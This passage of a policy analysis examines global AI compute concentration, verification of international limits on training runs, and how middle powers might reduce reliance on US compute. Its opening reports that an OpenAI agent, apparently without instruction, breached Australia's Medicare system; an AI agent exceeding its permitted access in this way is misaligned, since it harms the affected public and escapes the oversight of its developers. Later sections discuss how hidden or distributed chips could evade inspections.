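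Australia could repair its own system and embarrass OpenAI. Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained directly to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). OpenAI apologised on September 29 and promised money for cyber defences and a local response task force (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*). A week later its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney, but Altman did not (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

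Australia also had some leverage as a host of data centres. The breach increased scrutiny of data centre approvals, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). American companies that want to build in Australia therefore have a reason to stay on good terms with its government, even if their sites have nothing to do with the incident.

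Bot Mutiny, which tracks AI incidents, reported in *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law. Distance was only part of the difficulty in punishing OpenAI. Australia could claim territorial jurisdiction because the damage was to an Australian server, but hacking laws usually apply to people who intend to break in, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have told the agent to do so.

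The Australian government has accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the breach. One is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies whose models cause harm they did not take reasonable steps to stop. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for a safety regulator that could fine companies for breaching security duties, refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report incidents quickly. Legislation is due in 2027. The breach strengthened plans that already existed. In August, before OpenAI had told anyone in Canberra about the breach, the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) was already expecting a bill on national AI standards.

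The planned standards would cover every stage of development, including work done in the United States. In effect, Australia would let OpenAI sell ChatGPT to Australians only if it kept its unreleased agents in California under control. Making sales conditional on how a company develops AI could work for duties that leave a visible trace, such as publishing a safety plan. Verifying what an internal agent did on an American server would be much harder. To prosecute an executive who stayed in California, the regulator would also need the United States to extradite them.

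OpenAI took almost eight weeks to record the breach and another four to report it, so a duty to report breaches immediately on discovery would have shortened the delay by only four weeks. To catch the agent earlier, OpenAI would have had to monitor it more closely while it worked, and only the US government was in a good position to check that it did. The United States had no general law requiring such monitoring either, so its membership of an AI agreement would have made a difference only if the agreement had led to one.

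### A treaty that needs 55% of the world's AI compute

The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty on greenhouse gas emissions, took effect without the United States. It needed ratification by at least 55 countries, including enough industrialised countries to account for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for 36.1%, so when President George W. Bush rejected the treaty in 2001, the other industrialised countries, with 63.9%, could still meet the threshold.

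Russia then became indispensable because it accounted for 17.4%, and the countries other than Russia and the United States could reach only 46.5%. In May 2004 the EU agreed terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin promised the same day to speed up ratification. Russia ratified in November, raising the total from 44.2% to 61.6%, and the protocol took effect in February 2005.

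As an illustration, an AI treaty with a similar threshold might require ratification by countries that together host 55% of the world's AI compute. The customs-based estimate puts the United States' share at 72%.

| | Kyoto Protocol | Imaginary AI treaty |
|---|---|---|
| What the threshold counts | Industrialised countries' CO₂ emissions in 1990 | World's AI compute |
| Share needed | 55% | 55% |
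| US share | 36.1% | 72% |
| Most that other countries could supply | 63.9% | 28% |
| Can it take effect without the United States? | Yes, and it did | No |

Even if every other country ratified the AI treaty, it would be 27 percentage points short of the threshold. The other countries could reach the threshold only if the US share fell to 45%, and all the estimates that isolate AI are well above that.

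Drafters could avoid the problem by choosing a different threshold. If they required 20% of AI compute, countries other than the United States could bring the treaty into force, but they would need China, whose 10% would give it the veto that Russia had over Kyoto. At 18% or less, the treaty would need neither China nor the United States. Drafters could also count the power of all data centres instead of AI compute. The International Data Center Authority estimates that the United States has 43% of that power, which leaves other countries with 57%, just enough to pass a 55% threshold. Or drafters could require only a set number of countries to ratify. The treaty banning anti-personnel landmines needed 40 ratifications, and it took effect in 1999 without the United States, Russia or China.

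However, a lower threshold would not make a limit on frontier training effective. The Kyoto Protocol did not bind the United States either, but each tonne of carbon dioxide that Germany avoided did the same good whatever Americans emitted. The benefits of limits on dangerous AI may not accumulate in this way. If the aim is to ensure that nobody builds a certain kind of model, one unrestrained developer in Texas can defeat everyone else's efforts. Until such developers are restrained, other governments have little reason to hold back their own companies.

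Product rules can help even if only some countries adopt them. If Japan, India and the EU agreed to require the same safety tests before a model went on sale, their citizens would immediately get some protection, and each additional country that joined would make it more expensive for a developer to refuse the tests.

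## Would concentration make an agreement that includes the United States easier to enforce?

If the United States joined an agreement to limit AI training, the concentration of compute would make inspection much easier. On the customs-based estimate, the United States hosts about 72% of the world's AI compute and China about 10%, so these two governments could open more than four-fifths of it to inspection. Without the United States, the same limit would cover at most 28%. Concentration helps most with finding and monitoring large data centres and much less with small ones. It could also make the United States harder to punish for breaking the rules.

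Frontier training is even more concentrated. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* attributes nearly all of the estimated training compute in a database of notable models to developers in the United States and China. Inspectors would also have few operators to watch, since seven American companies own about 77% of the world's AI compute. New chips pass through only a handful of factories. Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need.

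Large sites are also hard to disguise. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts. Its computers fit in a building of 2,000 square metres, but cooling them takes an array of cooling towers or large chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so an array of them beside a small building is unusual and visible from above. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four below that size.

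Power records are less conclusive because other kinds of sites also draw large, steady loads. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10 gigawatts, and smelters and paper mills also run day and night. Inspectors can use the records to decide where to look, but they have to visit to find out what is using the power.

An agreement between the United States and China would still need other countries to take part, because 18% of AI compute was located elsewhere at the end of 2025. That share came to about 3 million H100-equivalents, roughly twice what xAI's Colossus 2 data centre holds now.

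### How a verified limit would work

The most detailed public draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a five-hundredth of what Grok 4 used. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval, and smaller ones would face no controls. Three other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the ban at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷.

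Each country would first have 120 days to register every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and to list the location, type and number of its chips. It would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to a declared data centre.

Inspectors would then visit the sites and compare the chips with the register. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors start with clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, reach those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, and take two years over the rest. Owners of small clusters would have to move their chips into larger monitored sites, but could keep using them remotely.

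Before a run in the monitored range, the developer would report its code, its data and the number of operations it planned to use. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Cameras and power meters would help them check that the chips did only the declared work. If inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch those chips off.

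Governments would search for undeclared chips throughout, comparing satellite images, electricity use and sales records, and offering asylum to whistleblowers. They could also request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, which the host country would have to open within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

Under the draft agreement, a country accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation didn't satisfy the other members, they could demand more monitoring, make the country give up chips or impose sanctions. As a last resort, the draft allows sabotage and military strikes on data centres.

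The last two steps have a serious weakness. The agreement would be governed by an executive council that decides by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. Either government could therefore block a challenge inspection on its own soil or a formal finding that it had cheated. A veto would look suspicious, and Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. But suspicion would not stop a training run in Texas, so the remaining deterrent would be China's possible response, such as resuming its own large runs.

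### Which methods are ready?

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts to work out how rival states could check each other's large-scale use of AI chips. They describe six largely independent layers of verification, of which three rely on people and could start soon, and three rely on technology that a determined state could probably still defeat.

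| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Usable now | Needs many inspectors and is not continuous |
| Satellite images | Usable now for sites above about 10 MW | Cannot show what the chips compute |
| Whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence | Usable now | Nobody knows how much they would catch |
| Devices that read traffic between chips | Needs development | Both sides must trust the device |
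| Power sensors, combined with rerunning declared work | Needs development | Operators might fake the evidence |
| Security features inside chips | Needs development | Insecure chips may need replacing |

Inspectors can already count chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable" and the most straightforward method, but cites auditing experts who judge the strictest form not yet feasible. That form includes short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample chips and continuous checks for deception.

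It is much harder to establish what the chips are doing without seeing a company's secrets. One approach is to rerun part of the declared work. The developer saves snapshots of its model during training, and inspectors repeat the steps between two snapshots on a small cluster that both sides trust. If the results match, that part of the declaration is probably true. The power sensors then help show whether the chips were also running an undeclared job at the same time.

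Inspectors could also limit the speed of the cables between chips. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections than inference, so an operator with slow cables could run models for customers but not train a large one. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway on the link between a data centre and the outside world, which would record the traffic for later checks. The paper does not cover undeclared sites.

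Better chips could eventually make inspectors less necessary. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that strong security features would take two to five years to develop, and in late 2025 they knew of no significant progress since it was made. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest installing such features first in the data centres that train the most powerful models. Records from those sites could confirm how much compute a run used, or help to establish what happened when a model misbehaved during testing. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that these records would reveal nothing about data centres without the new hardware.

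### How much would inspecting the largest sites cover?

Inspecting a few dozen giant campuses would probably not be enough to enforce an agreement. In late November 2026, the five largest sites in Epoch AI's database, all American, had a combined 4.9 million H100-equivalents. That is roughly a tenth of the world total, if growth has continued at its recent rate.

Epoch AI's longer July list covered about 27% of deployed AI compute, according to Liang, but the basis of that figure is unclear. Liang puts the combined capacity of the more than 60 sites in operation or under construction at about 12 million H100-equivalents. If that were 27% of the total, the world would have had about 44 million. It had only 17.1 million at the end of 2025, and at the usual growth rate it would have reached about 33 million by July. Perhaps the 12 million includes chips planned for unfinished sites, while the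 27% covers only working chips, which would be about 9 million.

The sites on Epoch AI's September list held 44% of the world's AI compute. That percentage measures how much Epoch AI had found, not how much of the world's compute is in very large sites. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the database began with 13 American sites, which held about 15% of the world total. Inspectors with legal powers and sales records should find far more than Epoch AI can, but if they had visited only the sites on the September list, they would have missed more than half of the world's AI compute.

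Covering every data centre that satellites can reliably identify would be a larger job. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and there are certainly more now. But there is a precedent for monitoring on roughly this scale, since the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities. Many of the data centres also run no AI, so inspectors could rule them out after one visit.

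### What could stay hidden?

Inspectors would have the most trouble with chips that nobody declared. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to a particular company. Smaller companies probably own many of the others, and some were smuggled into China. Koopmanschap and Barten think perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for after further tracing.

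A million chips in one place would draw about a gigawatt, and satellites would find them. To hide them, a government would have to divide them among many smaller sites. How much that matters depends on the limit. The table uses Scher and colleagues' assumption that chips run at half of their peak 8-bit speed.

| Hidden cluster (H100-equivalents) | How visible it is | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
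|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very hard to hide | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | Satellites usually find it, unless the owner disguises it | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | Its chillers look like those of a hospital or hotel | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container | 4 months | 320 years |

If the limit on training compute were 10²⁷ FLOP, satellites would catch most serious cheating, because anyone using fewer than 10,000 chips would need more than three years to exceed it. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, a cluster that satellites cannot distinguish from a hotel could exceed it in under two weeks, so inspectors would depend on sales records and informants. The higher limit is easier to enforce, but it would allow models trained with twice the compute of Grok 4.

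Even the looser limit would get harder to enforce each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, governments would have to lower a limit of 10²⁷ operations to about 10²⁴ in a little over six years to keep blocking models of the same ability. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold on its own.

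Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that makes training more efficient. They acknowledge that this ban is controversial, and it would be difficult to police. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and propose interviewing researchers and tracking where they work. The concentration of data centres would be of little help, because researchers can develop ideas for more efficient training without a large data centre.

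Developers may also learn to train models well across many sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes distributed training, in which one developer links several of its own clusters, from decentralised training, in which many volunteers contribute their machines. New methods let chips exchange much less data, so the links between sites can be slower. A developer could then split a large run into pieces that each look too small to regulate, making the run harder for officials to detect or shut down.

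The draft agreement counts chips as one cluster if they work together, wherever they are, so developers could not legally avoid the limit by splitting a cluster across sites. Inspectors would still have to find all the chips. At declared sites, they could look for heavy traffic to other data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as limits fall, the search for hidden chips is likely to fail first, while monitoring declared chips and tracking new ones should remain more effective. Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to remain useful, which is plausible because a training run spread across sites still needs chips.

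### Who would give up more?

American companies would bear most of the burden of inspection because the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. Chinese inspectors would work in the buildings where American developers keep their most valuable models. The draft forbids inspectors from taking data away, but it requires the coalition's technical staff to share everything they receive with both governments. That seems to include the training code that developers submit. American developers would surely object to this.

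The United States would also learn more from inspections than China would, because public records already reveal a lot about American sites and much less about Chinese ones.

China's main worry would be that a freeze would make the American lead permanent. Whether it would depends on what governments freeze. A freeze on the number of chips would leave the United States with roughly six times as many H100-equivalents as China, based on totals for the end of 2025. A ceiling on the size of training runs would affect the two countries much more equally. A thousand H100-equivalents could reach the draft's ceiling in 12 days, and China has almost two million, so its developers could train models as large as any allowed in the United States.

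American developers would keep one advantage under such a ceiling. Companies could keep using models they had trained before the agreement, with only limited changes, and the best of these are American. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that a Chinese company would need around six months to catch up if the United States paused alone. For China, staying six months behind would be a smaller concession than accepting a sixth of the chips.

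For the same reason, the United States might refuse. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan. Under an equal ceiling, the United States could use its larger stock of chips to serve more customers but not to train a more powerful model. The draft also includes a presumption of approval for chip sales between members, so China could buy the advanced Nvidia chips that Washington has tried to keep from it since 2022. The United States would keep a veto over sales of chipmaking equipment. China would have a veto equal to America's, although it has only a tenth of the world's AI compute.

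A further problem is that the United States could resume training faster than China if the agreement collapsed. At half of peak speed, Colossus 2 alone could perform 10²⁷ operations in about eight days, while China's Horinger campus would need almost five months. China would have reason to fear that the United States could leave the agreement and pull ahead before anyone could respond.

To prevent this, the draft requires a year's notice, during which the departing country must hand over or disable its large clusters. A US government that had decided to leave seems unlikely to agree to disable Colossus 2. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips, or moving important clusters to third countries. Moving the clusters would reduce the concentration that makes inspection easy, but it might make the deal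 seem safer to China.

### Could the two governments still agree?

Arms control treaties have used equal ceilings. The 1991 START I treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 deployed nuclear warheads each. Both had to phase out more than 4,000, so they gave up similar amounts. An equal ceiling on chips would make the United States give up far more than China, which is a good reason to limit training runs instead. The remaining difficulty is that the side with more chips could still restart training faster.

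Governments could also accept limits in stages. Scher and colleagues imagine the United States and China beginning with a joint declaration and limited lists of chips. They would later exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems and warn each other before very large training runs. They would accept binding limits only after testing the inspections. The dialogue and incident channel that the two countries agreed to in September 2026 would fit the early stages.

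Expanding an agreement in stages lets each government stop if the other cheats, without losing much. It also means that each stage can cover only what inspectors are able to check at the time. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because they were difficult to detect. An early AI agreement could likewise cover only clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents. The drawback is that smaller clusters become more capable with each year of negotiation.

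A shared fear of accidents would probably be the strongest motive for accepting an unequal bargain. Baker and colleagues point out that rivals have cooperated quickly after a scare, as the United States and the Soviet Union did after the Cuban Missile Crisis. They add that states may refuse to hold back without proof that others are doing the same, since restraint by one side could leave it weaker and the world no safer. If both governments thought a runaway model from either country could harm them, a six-month lead would matter much less. If only one thought so, it would have to offer the other a different incentive to agree.

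AI companies face a similar problem on a smaller scale. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares it to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do better by betraying the other, although both would gain from cooperating. Sam Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause model training. He later said developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development" while society prepared. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that does not.

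### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among them. The signatories warn that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that nobody can say how much this would speed up progress.

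MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) reports that the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for a pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarises their argument as saying that no company or country can slow AI development alone.

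OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The companies gave up little by doing so, since the letter would not slow them down until governments had built the tools and agreed to use them. Congressman Josh Gottheimer added his support on August 4, and his office reported more than 1,300 signatures in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026).

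The United States could pay for secure chips, network monitors and trial inspections now, without giving up any of its lead or waiting for China. It could also test them domestically, where most of the world's AI chips are. Baker and colleagues recommend much the same, including pilot programmes and paid attempts to defeat the equipment. If the two governments agreed on a limit before starting this work, they might wait years for technology they both trusted, while the clusters they needed to find kept getting smaller.

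## What can other countries do to depend less on US compute?

Governments that can't count on Washington to accept limits, or to keep selling them chips and models, can try to depend less on American compute, but they start far behind. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, all of Europe's large, publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than the single campus Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major AI cluster publicly known to be running.

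That comparison leaves out small and undisclosed sites. Europe 2031, which lists European AI data centres as small as 10 megawatts, puts Europe's share of the world's AI compute at about 5%. That share would have been roughly 850,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, fewer than Anthropic alone was using.

| Strategy | Cost | Time | What a country gains | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
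| Build at home | About €30 billion for the EU's seven planned sites | 2028 or later | Machines it can inspect, tax and shut down | American chips |
| Buy "sovereign" services | More than ordinary cloud services | Months | Better protection of data, sometimes local operation | American chips and software |
| Pool capacity with allies | Shared, but very large | Years | More sites and perhaps a say in joint rules | The United States, in the best-known plan |
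| Bargain with the chip supply chain | Little to threaten, a lot to carry out | Years for the full effect | Concessions on access | American goodwill on trade and defence |

### Building at home

In July 2026 the EU invited bids to build up to seven AI gigafactories. Holland High Tech, a Dutch technology organisation, lists four medium-sized sites with at least 75,000 AI chips each and three large ones with at least 100,000 each, or at least 600,000 chips if all seven are built. If each chip matched Nvidia's B200, 600,000 of them would equal 1.5 million H100s, as much as Colossus 2 alone had in November 2026. The chips installed will probably be faster than the B200, but American companies will be buying the same ones.

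The EU and its member states would provide about €10 billion for seven AI gigafactories, and they hope to attract another €20 billion from private investors. The total is about 5% of what the biggest US technology companies expect to spend on computing clusters in 2026 alone. Only about €1 billion of it was committed at the launch, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026).

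The organisers of the EU's AI gigafactory competition have extended its deadlines twice. In October they moved the deadline from November 12 to December 3 after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids is weak evidence of low demand, since bidders for large contracts often submit at the last moment. The deadline for the first part of the competition is now February 4, 2027, to give national governments time to finish their budgets, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Bidders for the second part, including a Spanish group with Telefónica and Banco Santander, have until December 30, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026).

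Winning gigafactories must begin operating within 18 months of signing a contract (Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*), which means late 2028 if they sign in the spring of 2027. This is ambitious because the Carnegie cost model allows two years even for a US site. A gigafactory could probably meet the deadline only on a site that already has power. France has four such sites next to power stations, where it promises an almost immediate grid connection, and the United Kingdom hopes its "AI Growth Zones" will shorten the wait for one by up to five years. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think governments should concentrate on measures like these, and expect the gigafactories to take much longer than commercial projects.

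The gigafactories would give Europe some control over compute. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, and 18 member states will buy computing time at the sites, so researchers and public authorities would have access that an American cloud company could not sell to someone else. But the chips will not be European, and the Commission has signed letters of intent on hardware with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, which are all American. Companies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and India may also join the bids, according to Economía Digital's *Bruselas abre las gigafactorías de IA a países de fuera* (2026), though the gigafactories will be in Europe and probably mostly European-owned.

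Building many more data centres may not raise Europe's share of the world's AI capacity. Europe 2031 forecasts that European AI capacity will grow from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 in 2031, with France hosting 37% of it. Europe's share would rise to 8% in 2028, then fall back to just over 5% as other regions kept building.

### Ownership rules for public computing

The Commission also proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act in June 2026. Its goals include tripling the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026). The more unusual part concerns public bodies that buy cloud services. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* describes four levels of assurance:

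| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Data centres in the EU |
| 2 | Demonstrated independence from non-EU countries |
| 3 | European ownership, control and staff |
| 4 | Transparency and control across the supply chain, with no interference from non-EU countries |

An Amazon data centre in Frankfurt could presumably meet level 1 but not level 3. A European company that uses Nvidia chips might struggle to meet level 4, depending on how strictly the final law defines interference.

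According to Huynh, each step up the levels towards independence means higher costs and, for a while, weaker services. The EU would accept these drawbacks only for sensitive work, and American companies would keep most of the rest. Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, expect the Act to preserve the status quo, partly because it treats dependence on foreign suppliers as an information security problem. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that critics from outside Europe object that the Act discriminates against them. The Act was still a proposal in mid-November, and its purchasing rules would not affect where private companies train their models.

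### India's tax holiday

India has chosen to attract foreign builders. It offers a twenty-year tax holiday to foreign data centre operators that serve customers worldwide, and the central government is encouraging states to find construction-ready sites. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an eligible 100-megawatt AI data centre could save more than $500 million in tax, about as much as it would gain from opening a year sooner.

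If all five gigawatts of very large projects announced in India qualified, they would save about $25 billion in tax at that rate. The cost to India could be much lower, because it loses no revenue on a data centre that would otherwise have been built elsewhere. Phillips-Robins and colleagues still think faster approvals would be cheaper, and they warn against fixing tax rules for decades while AI is changing the economy. Power lines between Indian states typically take 30 to 36 months to build, not counting delays from land disputes. One American company took six years after buying land in Mumbai to open a 100-megawatt site there.

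India's tax holiday would put more compute under its territorial jurisdiction, but much of it would belong to foreign companies and serve foreign customers. India is also supporting a domestic developer, Sarvam AI, to build a model trained mainly on Indian data. This model may do more for Indian users than a large American-owned data centre in India would.

### Buying sovereign services from American companies

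A government that can't wait until 2028 can buy a service that an American company markets as sovereign. Stanford HAI surveyed such offers from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. Its researchers are fairly critical of what the companies sell, although one researcher consults for Google and the institute has received money from at least four of the five companies.

The cloud services come in three kinds. In the simplest, the American company runs everything and adds technical protections. Microsoft, for example, lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud and withdraw access at any time. In the second kind, a local company operates the service with American technology. In France, S3NS, which the defence company Thales controls, uses Google's technology, and Bleu, a French joint venture, uses Microsoft's. The third kind is a disconnected system that runs in a customer's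 own secure building, mainly for defence and intelligence.

The services differ most in what would happen if the US government intervened.

| Type of service | US investigators demand data | Washington orders the service to stop |
|---|---|---|
| American company runs it | Encryption may make the data unreadable, but US law still applies to the company | Company may fight the order in court, but must obey if it loses |
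| Local company runs it | Local operator has a strong legal basis for refusing | Service could probably continue for a time without American updates |
| Disconnected system | American company has no routine access | System should keep running, though its software would age |

Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud falls between the first two kinds. Its staff must live in the EU, and it is separate from Amazon's other systems, but Amazon owns it through German subsidiaries. Stanford HAI therefore considers its legal protection narrower than that of the French services. Some "disconnected" systems may also be less isolated than the label suggests. None of the three kinds would help if the United States stopped selling new chips.

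Nvidia sells governments "AI factories", ready-made data centres that usually go to a national telecoms company. By June 2026 Stanford HAI had found examples in 25 countries, including Ecuador, Armenia and Vietnam. Some take as little as 90 days to install, which makes this the quickest way for a country to get AI compute within its borders. The customer then depends on Nvidia for replacements, and moving to a rival's chips can mean rewriting a lot of code. US export controls can also delay delivery, as they did with Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

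OpenAI gives partner countries access to its models, which they can adapt to local languages and public services but cannot inspect or alter more deeply. It had 18 such partnerships in June 2026, about half of them linked to its Stargate data centre programme. A partner can lose a planned site without any government's involvement, as Britain did when OpenAI shelved Stargate UK.

Local suppliers give governments more choice. The European Central Bank, for example, chose the French company OVHcloud to provide sovereign cloud services for its digital euro project. But local suppliers also mostly use American chips. Stanford HAI suggests that governments make more use of open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for others to download and run. A ministry running such a model on its own servers would have been unaffected when Washington restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026,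 because nobody could have withdrawn its copy. It would have needed suitable hardware, though, and might have had to accept a less capable model.

### Pooling capacity with allies

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that democracies should build AI infrastructure together. The coalition they propose would have no formal organisation, and its members would not have to agree on every aspect of AI policy. Members could approve one another's investments faster, recognise one another's safety tests and adopt common rules for reporting incidents. The United States could give members easier access to advanced chips.

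Pooling computing capacity across countries makes physical sense. Canada has hydropower, northern Europe has wind and a cool climate, and Australia has abundant sun. The United States generates less electricity than China, but together with its major allies and India it generates much more. Spreading sites across these countries would also make the network less vulnerable to a single war or power failure, and the local opposition that delays American projects might be weaker if no one country had to host so many.

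It is much less clear who would set the coalition's rules. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say that countries with the most advanced developers have the "first claim", while those that host the infrastructure would have a substantial say. The United States has both, and the paper also recommends American leadership, partly because a coalition would tie its members to American technology. A partner such as Canada might therefore rely less on data centres in Texas but more on American companies operating in Canada. It would gain tax revenue and the power to inspect the data centres on its territory, but a loose network would give it no way to outvote the United States.

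The US restrictions on Fable and Mythos applied to allies too, which shows why dependence on the United States matters. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call allies' worries about American reliability "understandable" but regard American technology as indispensable. They suggest that allies could negotiate the terms of their access to chips rather than accept terms set by the US government. For a country that joins such an agreement, a written guarantee of access would probably be worth more than a general promise of consultation.

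Countries could also pool resources without the United States. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) favours small groups of countries with complementary strengths over independence, which it considers unattainable. France and the UAE are already planning a joint data centre worth more than $30 billion. A forum post, *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, outlines a more ambitious plan in which several governments would fund a frontier developer and run it like a private company. They would treat the cost like that of a fighter jet, as spending that is not expected to make a profit.

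Such a group would begin with little compute, since American companies probably run about half of the compute outside the United States and China. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) therefore recommends that middle powers instead try to lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. This could make them richer, but it would also make losing access to the models more harmful.

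### Bargaining with machines, chips and memory

Some countries make things that American AI companies cannot do without. The Netherlands has ASML's lithography machines, Taiwan has TSMC's chip factories, and South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the fast memory. Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge that the United States could not quickly replace what its partners supply. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends specialisation as one of four approaches, because a country that dominates one part of the supply chain can use that position as leverage.

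If the Dutch government blocked exports of ASML's best machines until Washington guaranteed Europe's access to American models, chip factories would keep using the machines they had. Production would not fall at once unless ASML also withdrew its maintenance staff. The effect could be severe over several years, since Europe 2031 predicts that a shortage of these machines will be the main limit on the growth of AI compute.

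But the machines go to chip factories, many of them in Taiwan and South Korea, so the ban would hurt those countries as well as the United States. It would hurt Europe too, because its gigafactories need chips from the same factories. ASML would lose sales, and the United States could retaliate against the company directly because the light sources in its most advanced machines come from San Diego.

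Washington could also retaliate more widely. The post about Leicht mentions sweeping tariffs, less intelligence sharing, a block on Nvidia chips and limits on access to American AI coding tools. Trump's earlier threat to restrict chip exports over digital rules makes these plausible.

Taiwan has the most leverage but probably the least freedom to use it. If TSMC stopped supplying American companies, frontier developers would soon run short of chips. But TSMC would lose its biggest customers, and Taiwan would endanger the American support it relies on against China. South Korea, home to two of the three major suppliers of fast memory, also depends on the United States for its defence, and the third supplier, Micron, is American.

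Hosting data centres can also provide leverage. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare this leverage to the power of oil producers, and think that even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute could do real damage if the host could credibly threaten to take it offline. But a government that took American-owned machines offline would have trouble attracting more of them.

Threats of this kind are therefore more believable when they demand little. In Europe 2031's more ambitious scenario, Europe uses its position in the supply chain to obtain more American chips for its own data centres, which Nvidia would have no commercial reason to oppose. A government could also ask for several months' notice before any cut-off. A threat meant to win a veto over American training runs would be much less believable, because the Netherlands or Taiwan could lose more by carrying it out than they could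 hope to gain.

### Should influence depend on compute?

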